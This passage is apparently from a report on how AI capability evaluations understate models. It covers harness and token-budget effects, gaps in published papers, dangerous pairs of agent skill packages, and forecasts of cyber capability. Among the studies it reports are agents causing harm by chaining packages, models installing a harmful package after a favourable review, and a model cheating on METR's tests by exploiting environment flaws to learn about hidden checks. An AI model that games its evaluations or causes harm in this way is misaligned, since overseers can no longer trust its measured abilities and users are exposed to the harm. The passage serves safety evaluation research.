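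The table shows the difference between each model's results with its best and worst harness on the harder questions. A software fault cut short some runs with Anthropic's models, so the table gives the difference both with those runs counted as failures and with them excluded.

| Model | Difference, faulty runs counted as failures | Difference, faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
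| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

Excluding the faulty runs, Opus's score was 56 per cent with ReAct and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. That was true of the Anthropic models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest of them, had the largest difference in score between harnesses.

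Some of this may be due to tools. ReAct had a different web tool from the other two harnesses and lacked their text editor. Those two harnesses had the same tools, and Opus improved by about the same amount with each over the whole test, so better tools could explain much of its improvement. This makes little practical difference to a tester, because tools are part of the harness and users can change them too.

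A more elaborate harness can also hide ability. On the easier questions, Haiku scored only 22.6 per cent when it had to plan everything first, 23 points below its best result. The recursive harness described earlier also made a weaker model worse. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows one way this can happen. Gringras tested six models on measures of safe behaviour, such as avoiding bias and flattery, and found that two harnesses hardly changed the average result while a third lowered it by 7.3 points. The third harness split each question among several calls to the model and usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so in most calls the model was answering a different question. Under that harness, the score for avoiding flattery fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

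Gringras measured behaviour rather than capability, but the variation between models matters for capability tests too. A harness that makes no difference on average may still greatly affect the model a developer is about to release. The safest course is to try several harnesses and keep the best result.

The most striking recent example involves GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that had met the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity two days earlier. As Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported on 3 September, it received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the details:

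| Harness | What the model keeps as it plays | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

Astra did better for less money, so a larger budget cannot explain the difference. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". On the runs solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens. Preserving the model's earlier work apparently helped far more than raising its reasoning effort and then discarding most of the reasoning.

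Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described this harness's two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, and their effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was puzzled by that model's low scores because it had done so well elsewhere. A developer may therefore know how to get much more out of its model than an outside tester can. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's models alike, so it is good for comparing them but poor for finding the most that any one of them can do.

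### What published evaluations leave out

Readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the test unless they know the settings used. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 academic papers, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found that they rarely give enough information. Among papers whose full text was available, 21.2 per cent of those on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was on, and 5.6 per cent of those on models that can use tools stated whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, about 1 per cent, gave every setting that applied.

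The models were often old as well. The audit compared them on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. The gap between tested and available models widened by about 4 points a year.

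The gap depends heavily on when the tests were run, and fewer than a fifth of the papers gave a date. For the rest, the audit generally assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Other assumptions gave medians from 3.8 to 14.8 points, and the 746 papers with a known date and a model on the index had a median of 3.5. Papers that give a date may be more careful in other ways, so neither 3.5 nor 10.45 is clearly the right figure for the whole literature.

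Even so, the conclusions in about half of the abstracts were about "AI" or language models in general, not just the models tested. Such a paper shows only that an older model failed at a task under unknown settings, but a reader could easily take it as evidence that no model can do the task.

The audit cannot show how many papers used weak elicitation, since an author may use good settings without reporting them. It also covers academic papers, not the pre-release tests of developers, who can test their newest models and have much more reason to try hard to bring out their full abilities. The results are therefore a reason for caution about what outsiders can learn from the literature, but they don't estimate how much developers miss.

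### Combinations that nobody tried

Researchers measure the effect of a larger budget or a better harness by running the same task twice and comparing the scores. They cannot do this for an untried combination of skills, because nobody has written the task and there is no earlier score. The compute-equivalent gain does not help either. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many of the agents they reviewed, including one that used GPT-4 to run chemistry experiments with laboratory equipment, because the bare model could not do such tasks at all.

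The evidence for this kind of overhang is therefore indirect. Experiments such as *Skill-Mix* show that models can combine skills in ways that are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Users have found a few ordinary combinations after release, such as turning a plain description into a web page. These findings are good reasons to think that released models have abilities nobody has looked for, but they don't show how many there are or what share would be hazardous.

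Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and testers could borrow their method. Suppose two teams search the same model separately for hazardous abilities. One finds 30 and the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it found 60 per cent of all the abilities, there are about 30/0.6 = 50 in total. In general,

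total ≈ (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both

Together the teams found 38 different abilities, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The estimate of 12 is probably too low, because people with similar training look in similar places, so their findings overlap more than they would by chance. Teams from very different professions would give a better estimate, but even they could not account for combinations that no human would think of trying.

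### Whether the gains apply to hazardous tasks

Most of these measurements come from harmless benchmarks, whose answers are easy to check. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts at Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether it was right, but only 9.3 points without that feedback. Such feedback is scarcer for harms that depend on physical work.

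A larger budget may also help less on tasks that depend mainly on what a model knows. This could explain the flat results on HealthBench, though McFadyen and colleagues note that the grading or the harness could also be responsible. If advising on a dangerous biological project is similar to the medical conversations in HealthBench, letting the model write for longer will add little, though a harness that searches the scientific literature might still add a good deal. McFadyen and colleagues, Starace and ARC Prize did not measure the effect on dangerous biological or chemical tasks, so a margin for those is mostly a guess.

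Cyberattacks often give quick feedback, and AISI found that models keep improving at simulated attacks as their budgets grow. A wider safety margin is therefore reasonable for cybersecurity than for tasks with slow or unreliable feedback, at least until someone measures how much larger budgets improve performance on those tasks.

### What would settle the safety margin

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety margin, or "safety buffer". In an earlier example, testers allowed 20 points for a year of better scaffolds. That margin would cover the gain from a larger budget on FrontierMath and every difference between harnesses for Gemini and GPT-5.5 on GAIA, but not the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores.

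These studies compare an ordinary test with a better one, but a margin has to cover the difference between the developer's best test on release day and the best that anyone can do later. Developers who already use large budgets and good harnesses have less left to gain on release day, but outsiders then have a year or more to find better methods.

Developers could estimate the part of the margin that depends on budget before release. McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast a score is still rising at the limit by comparing it with the score at half the budget:

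points per tenfold increase = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Suppose a model scores 27.6 per cent with 25 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, the test's limit. Its score is rising by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in tokens (2.4/0.301). An attacker who used 100 times the limit might therefore reach about 46 per cent, so the margin added to the test score for token budget alone should be at least 16 points. The real curve may flatten sooner, or it may rise faster if the model completes a step that makes the rest of the task possible. Testing at three or four budgets would show which is more likely.

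The gains from a larger budget and a better harness can overlap, so testers should not just add a separate allowance for harnesses. In the adapter, turning Astra's reasoning down to "none" lowered its score by only about 3 points, so a good harness had replaced most of the need for extra thinking. The combined gain can also be larger than the sum of the separate gains, when a model can only make use of a large budget with the right harness. To find out which happens, researchers would need to test each model four ways: with the original setup, with only a larger budget, with only a better harness, and with both.

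The year-long experiment with a stored model, proposed earlier, would measure the later gains for one release. Setting a margin would require the same experiment on many releases, with test tasks from the hazardous field in question. It would also have to look at the largest gains, because a margin that covers the average gain will fail for many models. If researchers have retested n models and the next one is similar to them, the chance that it will gain more than any of the others did is at most

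1 / (n + 1)

A margin equal to the largest gain seen in four models could be too small for the next model one time in five. Reducing that to one in 20 would take 19 models. Both figures may be optimistic, because newer models have tended to use large budgets better than earlier ones.

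## How often combinations of harmless parts are dangerous

Untried skill combinations matter only if some of them are dangerous. The closest thing to a measured rate of dangerous combinations comes from skill packages, the add-ons users install to extend an agent.

The rate for packages is not an estimate for learned skills, because the two differ in ways that affect the rate. Anyone can count the packages in a registry, but nobody has a list of a model's skills. Two packages are available together as soon as a user installs both, whereas a model may have two skills and still fail to combine them. A package also mostly gives an agent access to something, such as files or the internet, while a learned skill is an ability. Measuring the rate poses the same problem for both, however, because safe parts can form an unsafe whole, as Spera proved, and someone has to check which of the combinations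 that look dangerous actually are.

### Counting dangerous pairs

*When Safe Skills Collide* measures the rate for packages with a method called SkillReact:

1. The researchers tried to download all 5,128 packages they found in ClawHub, a public registry, and obtained 1,520.
2. A program searched each package's text and code for signs of eight kinds of access, such as reading files, using passwords and sending data over the internet.
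3. The program compared each package with ten forbidden patterns. One pattern is being able both to read files and to send data out, which could leak private files. On their own, 869 packages matched a pattern. The other 651 counted as safe.
4. The 651 safe packages form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs.
5. The program added together the access of the two packages in each pair and flagged the pair if the total matched a pattern. It flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25 per cent.

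A fifth is an unreliable estimate of how many of these pairs are dangerous, because the program matches words. For example, it can count a package as using passwords when the description says that the package doesn't need any. The researchers had a language model label 50 packages for comparison. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of labels scored 0.17 overall and 0.03 for reading files.

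Even with perfect labels, the raw rate would mostly measure how common each kind of access is. If 20 per cent of packages can read files and a different 40 per cent can send data, then 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of pairs will have one of each, whatever the packages are for. SkillReact flagged about that share of pairs for this pattern. When the researchers switched off the program's detection of outgoing data, the overall rate fell by 92 per cent.

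They therefore audited a sample of hits, where a hit is one pair matching one pattern. A pair can match several patterns, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits. The researchers drew 20 hits for each pattern and used two language models to assess each one. A person then decided whether both packages really had the access and whether the danger could plausibly follow, and judged 39 of the 200 hits valid. Weighting by how common each pattern is gives an estimate that 18.2 per cent of all hits are valid, with a 95 per cent interval from 11.3 to 27.4 per cent.

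This is much better evidence than the raw rate, but it depends on a few judgements by one person, who had already seen the two models' answers and never overruled them when they matched. The most common pattern makes up 43 per cent of all hits, and only 2 of its 20 sampled hits were valid. One more valid hit in that sample would have raised the overall figure by about two percentage points.

The paper also estimates that about 4 per cent of all pairs are dangerous, by multiplying 22.25 per cent by 18.2 per cent. This assumes that flagged pairs are valid as often as hits are, which may be false. If one pair had three valid hits and nine other pairs had one invalid hit each, 25 per cent of the hits (3 of 12) would be valid but only 10 per cent of the pairs (1 of 10), so the estimate would be too high. It could also be too low. If every valid hit belonged to a different pair, the estimate would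 be 6.8 per cent.

These estimates leave out any dangers among the 164,500 pairs that the program did not flag, because the audit did not sample them. They also cover much milder harms than OpenAI's framework, which covers harms such as the deaths of thousands of people. A valid hit usually means that someone's private data could leak.

Even if only 4 per cent of pairs were dangerous, a user with ten individually safe packages would have about two dangerous pairs on average, because ten packages form 45 pairs.

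### What models do with a dangerous pair

A dangerous pair does no harm until an agent uses it, so the researchers tested whether models would. They showed each model the text of real packages and directly asked for a two-stage harmful action. Each model had nine trials with the same three pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands for both stages in every trial, Claude Opus 4.7 issued commands for only the first stage in eight trials and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

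Another version of the test evaluated six models from other companies on their written replies instead of commands. Three complied fully every time, and Qwen3.7-Max complied fully once.

A model's behaviour also depended on how the researchers presented the packages. In a different set of trials, which used short descriptions of what each package could do, Sonnet attempted something forbidden in 10 of 27 trials and Haiku in 4. With real package texts, Sonnet made no attempts in 80 trials across several kinds of harm. The two sets of trials used different mixtures of requests, so the comparison is not clean, but the results are a reason not to treat a model's willingness to attempt forbidden actions as fixed.

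The most informative experiment kept the harmful request the same and changed only the packages. It used the six models from other companies, with three runs each.

| Packages installed | Replies that complied, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| One package from the dangerous pair | 12 |
| The other package from the pair | 11 |
| Two unrelated packages | 12 |
| The dangerous pair | 11 |

The pair did not make the models more likely to comply, and the models complied most often with no packages. The paper concludes that a combination of packages determines which actions an agent can take, while whether it takes them depends on the model. A registry can therefore measure which actions a combination makes possible without knowing which model a user will run, but it can't predict harm from that alone.

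This experiment tests only the second half of the conclusion. The models just had to write a reply, which they could do without any packages, so having both packages did not let them do anything more. To test the first half, researchers would need a harm that an agent can cause only with both packages.

### When the task is ordinary

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested 150 made-up pairs of packages in which one package finds something and the other acts on it. For example, one might list the devices in a building and the other change their settings. The tasks used ordinary language and did not tell the agent to cause harm. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent changed something in a mock system and the change affected the target the first package had found.

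Nine models attempted each case five times under each condition. None of the trials was harmful when the models had no packages or only the one that finds things. The table shows the other results.

| Model | Harmful trials with only the acting package | Harmful trials with both packages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% |
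| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% |

Few of these models were close to the average. The two Claude models did no more harm with both packages than with one. GPT-5.5 did about eleven times as much harm as GPT-5.4, an earlier model from the same company. When the researchers told the models to use both packages, the average rose only to 35.9 per cent, so most of the harm did not depend on that instruction.

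The low rates with single packages are expected, because a trial counted as harmful only if one package's finding led to the other's action, which is nearly impossible when one of them is missing. How often models completed the chain when they had both packages is more informative.

Xie and colleagues describe the risk of using packages in a particular sequence as

risk = a × q

where a is the chance that the agent follows the sequence and q is the chance that harm results if it does. If an agent uses two packages together in half of its tasks, and harm follows in 60 per cent of those, the risk is 30 per cent. Training a model to stop and ask reduces a. Limiting what the second package can change reduces q.

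A second test shows that packages can combine dangerously even when neither gives the other any new access. The researchers asked five models to install a harmful package, sometimes after another package had produced a favourable security review. The review raised the average installation rate from 1.1 to 83.9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, which had done no harm with both packages in the first test, installed the harmful package every time after a favourable review. A model's resistance to one kind of dangerous combination is therefore poor evidence that it will resist another.

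A third test supports the argument less well. Ten models approved 15.7 per cent of risky requests when they had only irrelevant background information, 27.0 per cent when they had relevant background but no advice from a package, and 34.0 per cent when a package had given them strongly worded advice. Much of the increase therefore did not require a combination.

### Whether the two studies conflict

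In SkillReact's experiment, a dangerous pair of skills made models no more likely to comply, while Xie and colleagues found a large increase in harm. The two studies addressed different questions, as the table shows.

| | SkillReact's experiment | Xie and colleagues' first test |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | Real | Made up to work together |
| Request | Openly harmful | An ordinary task |
| Could the model do it without the pair? | Yes | Almost never |
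| What counted | A reply that complied | A harmful change in a mock system |
| Result without the pair | 94% with no packages | 0 to 1.4% |
| Result with the pair | 61% | 33.6% |

Installing two packages doesn't make a model that is willing to do something harmful any more willing. But an agent doing an ordinary job can cause harm by passing information from one package to another, which requires both. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may not recognise this danger, because nobody has made a harmful request.

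Multiplying the two headline results, 4 per cent and 33.6 per cent, would not show that about 1.3 per cent of real pairs lead to harm, because Xie and colleagues designed their pairs to be capable of harm and their tasks to give the agent an opportunity to cause it. In real use, a dangerous pair might stay installed on someone's computer for years without a task that needs both packages. A better experiment would give models ordinary tasks with the real pairs that SkillReact's auditor judged dangerous.

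### Checking every pair of phone apps

Security researchers faced a similar problem with Android phones in the 2010s. An app with permission to read a phone's location can pass the location to another app that lacks this permission but can send data over the internet. Each app may look acceptable on its own.

Checking every pair of apps turned out to be practical because most of the work is done on one app at a time. In *Collusive Data Leak and More* (2017), Bosu, Liu and colleagues analysed 110,150 apps and recorded what sensitive data each could pass on and what each did with data it received. This took about 6,340 hours of computing, but matching the senders with the receivers then took 82 minutes. In *MR-Droid*, Liu, Cai and colleagues needed less than 25 hours on 15 ordinary servers to check about 13 million pairs of apps that could exchange messages.

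Both studies found far lower rates than SkillReact's 4 per cent. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Study | Pairs | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosu and colleagues, Google Play apps | 5 billion | The receiving app writes or sends the data anywhere, even to a log on the phone | About 5 in a million |
| The same apps | 5 billion | The receiving app sends the data out over the internet or by text message | About 7 in 100 million |
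| Liu and colleagues | 13 million | A person confirmed that the apps worked together in a harmful way | At least 1.5 in a million |

The rate differs about seventyfold between the first two rows because they define a leak differently. Errors also affect the rate. Bosu and colleagues examined ten flagged pairs by hand and found that five of the receiving apps were not designed to process the data and might crash or do nothing.

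Liu and colleagues confirmed danger in all 6 pairs that their program had rated high-risk and in 14 of the 169 it had rated medium-risk. They checked only 10 of the roughly 13 million low-risk pairs and found no danger in them. By the formula used earlier for random tests, that result is consistent with up to 26 per cent of the low-risk pairs being dangerous. The true share is probably tiny, but 10 pairs are too few to show that.

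The results differ from SkillReact's partly because the Android programs checked whether one app could send a message that the other would accept, whereas SkillReact's program looked only for the necessary kinds of access. But part of the difference is probably real, because two phone apps can exchange only the messages their programmers provided for, while a language model can read any package's output and pass it to any other package. In this respect packages are more like learned skills than phone apps are, since the model combines the parts in both cases.

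The dangerous pairs also clustered, with just 34 sending apps accounting for all the pairs in the first row of the table. If dangerous pairs of packages cluster in the same way, many users will have none and a few will have a lot, and a registry could remove most of the danger by restricting a few packages.

### Why larger sets are harder

Checking all pairs takes little work, but SkillReact's 651 safe packages also form 46 million sets of three and 7.4 billion sets of four. *Towards Automated Android App Collusion Detection* (2016) calls a direct check of pairs, triplets and larger sets of apps "not practical given the search space". It suggests checking only the sets that people have on their phones.

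Another solution is to filter first. In *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming*, Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2017) used simple rules to pick out suspicious sets from more than 50,000 apps for slower methods to examine. They found a large group of real apps that coordinated because one software kit had put the same harmful code into all of them. A search for shared code can find a group like that without trying every possible set.

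Checking one particular set of packages is fast at any size. SkillReact includes a tool that adds up the access of everything a user has installed and compares the total with the ten patterns in less than a millisecond. However, none of the patterns can describe a danger that needs three packages. Three of them require three kinds of access, but each of these contains a shorter pattern that requires only two, so any set the tool flags already contains a flagged pair or a package that matches a pattern on its own. SkillReact's results therefore don't measure how often three safe packages are dangerous together when every pair among them is safe.

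Bosu and colleagues could have detected longer chains of apps, but found none among the 110,150 apps they analyzed. This is some evidence that long chains are rare between phone apps, where each link needs matching code, but it is much weaker evidence about agents, because an agent can link packages itself.

### Measuring the rate for learned skills

None of these studies measures how often combinations of learned skills are dangerous. To measure this, researchers would first have to choose which combinations to sample. They could draw random sets from a list, as *Skill-Mix* does, or take sets from records of what people ask models to do. Random sets would include many that nobody would use, while records of ordinary use would miss combinations that only a malicious person would try. The two rates could differ greatly, so a study should report both.

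For each set, at least two experts would judge whether a model combining those skills could materially help someone cause serious harm. They should work separately and without seeing any model's assessment, which would avoid the main weakness of SkillReact's audit. Testers would then use safe substitute tasks to check whether the model can combine the skills, and would separately record whether it refuses to.

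A cheap filter could again reduce the work, but the experts would also have to check some of the sets that it passed. If f is the share of sets that the filter flags, v the share of flagged sets that are dangerous, and m the share of unflagged sets that are dangerous, then

rate = f × v + (1 − f) × m

With SkillReact's figures for f and v, the first part is about 4 per cent, but the second is unknown. If m, the share of unflagged pairs that are dangerous, were 5 per cent, the total would be about 8 per cent, roughly twice the published estimate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that m is below 1 per cent, an auditor would have to check about 300 unflagged pairs and find none dangerous.

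The rate for learned skills may be far too low to measure this way. If experts checked 3,000 random sets of four skills and found nothing dangerous, they could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about one in 1,000. If two experts each spent 20 minutes on every set, the checks would take 2,000 hours in total, about a year's work for one person.

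## What late discoveries do to forecasts of dangerous capability

Developers and governments try to forecast when models will become dangerous so that they can prepare. They usually test successive models on the same tasks, fit a curve to the results and extend it to a level they consider dangerous. If the tests missed some of what the models could do, the curve is too low, and models will reach that level sooner than forecast or may already have reached it.

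### How a trend becomes a date

Many of these forecasts use the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two versions for software tasks, one for success half the time and one for success 80 per cent of the time. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If they double every D months, then

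months until danger = D × log₂(dangerous horizon / current horizon)

Suppose the current horizon is 2 hours and experts would consider 32 hours dangerous. That is four doublings away, so if horizons double every four months, the forecast is 16 months.

The forecast has a level error if the model can already do more than the test showed, and a slope error if progress is faster or slower than the fitted curve. Late discovery mainly causes level errors. If better elicitation multiplies the current horizon by g, the date moves earlier by

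D × log₂(g)

A harness that doubles the horizon therefore brings the date forward by four months, from 16 months away to 12, and a tenfold gain brings it forward by about 13 months. The shift does not depend on how distant the threshold is. If the gain g exceeds the ratio of the dangerous horizon to the current one, the model has already passed the threshold.

The shift disappears if experts set the threshold with the same weak test. For example, they might call a model dangerous once it outscores an earlier model that criminals found useful. If the test understates both models' capabilities by the same factor, the ratio of their scores is still right.

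When a forecast uses the wrong slope for a trend, its error grows the further ahead it extends. AISI first estimated a doubling time of 8 months for cyber tasks, and later 4.7 months. A threshold one doubling away is 8 months off by the first estimate and about 5 by the second, while a threshold four doublings away is 32 months off or 19.

### When a level error changes the slope

If testers underestimated every past model by the same factor, their estimate of the growth rate is still right and only the level needs correcting. Suppose they measured time horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours for three models released four months apart, and the true figures were 3, 6 and 12 hours. Both sets double every four months.

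The slope of the trend changes if testers underestimate newer models by more than older ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports this effect in cyber tests run with different token budgets. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the 80 per cent horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend across models released over the previous year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

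The table applies these results to the 32-hour threshold. It assumes a doubling time of 4.7 months at the small budget, although AISI estimated that doubling time over a longer period than it used for the 60 per cent figure.

| Basis of the forecast | Current horizon | Doubling time | Time until 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 2 hours | 4.7 months | 19 months |
| 50 million tokens, level corrected | 14 hours | 4.7 months | 6 months |
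| 50 million tokens, level and slope corrected | 14 hours | 2.9 months | 3.5 months |

Most of the change in this case comes from correcting the level, because the threshold is close. For a threshold of 1,000 hours, correcting the level would move the forecast date earlier by the same 13 months, and correcting the slope would move it another 11 months earlier.

Small token budgets distort the trend because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones newer models are just becoming able to do. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with the larger limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average.

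Late discovery can also make progress look faster than it is. If testers adopt a harness that doubles every model's horizon but use it only on the newest model, the latest four months will appear to contain two doublings instead of one. To avoid this, they need to retest older models with the new harness, which is not always possible. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and new testing software, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed a substantially different harness. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error.

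Even a correctly measured trend applies only to the conditions of the test. *Think Fast* (2026) measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning. The best models had time horizons of just over 3 minutes, and horizons had doubled every 373 days. These figures help estimate how much a model can work out without leaving a written record, but they would be badly misleading as a forecast of what the same models can do with written reasoning and tools.

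### Why dangers with many steps can arrive abruptly

A steady trend in horizons can still produce a sudden danger. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and any failure ends the attempt. By the formula p^k, raising the success rate of each step from 90 to 97 per cent raises that of the whole attack from about 3 to 38 per cent.

The next table assumes that the error rate at each step halves every four months. The number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing then roughly doubles every four months, as in the forecasts above.

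| Month | Success at each step | Average steps completed | Success at all 32 steps | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 4 | 90% | 9 | 3% | 29% |
| 8 | 95% | 15 | 19% | 88% |
| 12 | 97.5% | 22 | 44% | almost 100% |

A tester who makes ten attempts at a time and records only full successes will probably see none in month 4 and at least one in month 8. This looks like a jump, even though the model improved at a constant rate. A tester who counts completed steps gets more warning. A new harness that halves the errors of an already released model can also produce four months of this progress in a day.

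An attack on AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Axios had reported two finishes for GPT-5.5. The completion rate thus rose from zero for a model released in February 2026 to 60 per cent for one that AISI tested by May.

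The pattern resembles the table, but the simple model does not fit it well. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95 per cent at each step, so it should have finished about two attempts in ten. Mythos Preview's average implies that it should have finished between four and five. Both fell short, but with so few attempts this could be due to chance. Under the model, Opus 4.6 had about a 9 per cent probability of finishing none.

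A clearer problem is that the results depended on the token budget. In a separate paper, AISI reported that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. More tokens could not have helped if the first mistake had ended each attempt, so the model must have been recovering from mistakes or trying other approaches. AISI also found that no model finished the network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen gradual progress in the step counts but no completed attack.

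The steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always fails at the seventeenth step but can do the other 31 reliably. It will average 16 steps and never finish. If a later model or a better tool gets past that step, the finishing rate could rise from zero to nearly 100 per cent. Testers can't foresee this jump from the average number of steps, so they need to look at where the attempts stop.

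The simple model may describe a real attack better than it describes the test in one respect, because one mistake might end an attack on a defended network. The simulated network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off security alerts. The results therefore don't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

The threshold is also uncertain. AISI estimated in its paper that an expert would need 14 hours to complete the network, then raised the estimate to 20 hours in its later evaluation of Mythos Preview. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that difference alone moves a forecast by more than two months.

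### How recent forecasts have fared

The UK government announced in December 2025 that the length of some cyber tasks that models could do unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. As of 25 November, AISI's blog listed no newer doubling time for cyber tasks.

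AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction, and anyone who had used the first estimate as one would soon have forecast far too short a horizon. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months multiplies the horizon by 8, while a doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34.

This forecasting failure came mostly from newer models doing better under the same conditions, rather than from late discovery. AISI kept the budget at 2.5 million tokens and used a simple harness throughout. The late discovery was that the same models have longer horizons at 50 million tokens.

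The estimate had also looked robust, because leaving out any single model still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check shows whether the curve depends on one unusual past result, but it can't show whether the next model will follow the curve.

AISI was also running out of tasks that were hard enough. Only six took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small budget. Once a model does that, forecasters can tell from the test that its horizon is long, but not how long it is or how fast horizons are growing.

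Other measurements of the same kind give different doubling times:

| Measurement | Tasks and success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber, 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber, 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR's results, as fitted by AISI | Software, 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

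The figures for Lyptus, a research firm that tested its tasks on ten security professionals, come from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The three recent estimates are fairly close, given the differences in tasks and budgets. The choice of period matters more, because a forecaster using Lyptus's longer series would have expected much slower progress.

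For some models, even the current level depends on the testers' judgement. METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. It exploited flaws in the test environment, for instance to learn about hidden checks on its work. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

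Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times, succeeding honestly 40 times, failing 30 times and cheating 30 times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if testers count cheating as failure, 57 per cent if they leave those attempts out, and 70 per cent if they count them as successes. The task is beyond the model's 50 per cent horizon by the first method and within it by the other two. None of the three methods is obviously right, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly.

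By September, METR (2026) was assessing Claude Opus 5.5 mainly on long, difficult tasks. It used five of them over ten business days to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. That question is closer to what decision-makers want to know than a time horizon is, but five tasks are too few to establish a trend. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

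### Whether progress has left its trend

The strongest claim of a break in the trend concerns Anthropic. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a METR investigation found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with AI research. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.)

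The result surprised researchers who study the question. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding because some of the evidence is redacted.

Thezvi believes that AI progress is accelerating, but accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration shows clearly on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. A forecast based on public models may therefore be accurate for those models but lag behind what the leading developers already have. This differs from late discovery because the developer knows about the ability, even though outsiders do not.

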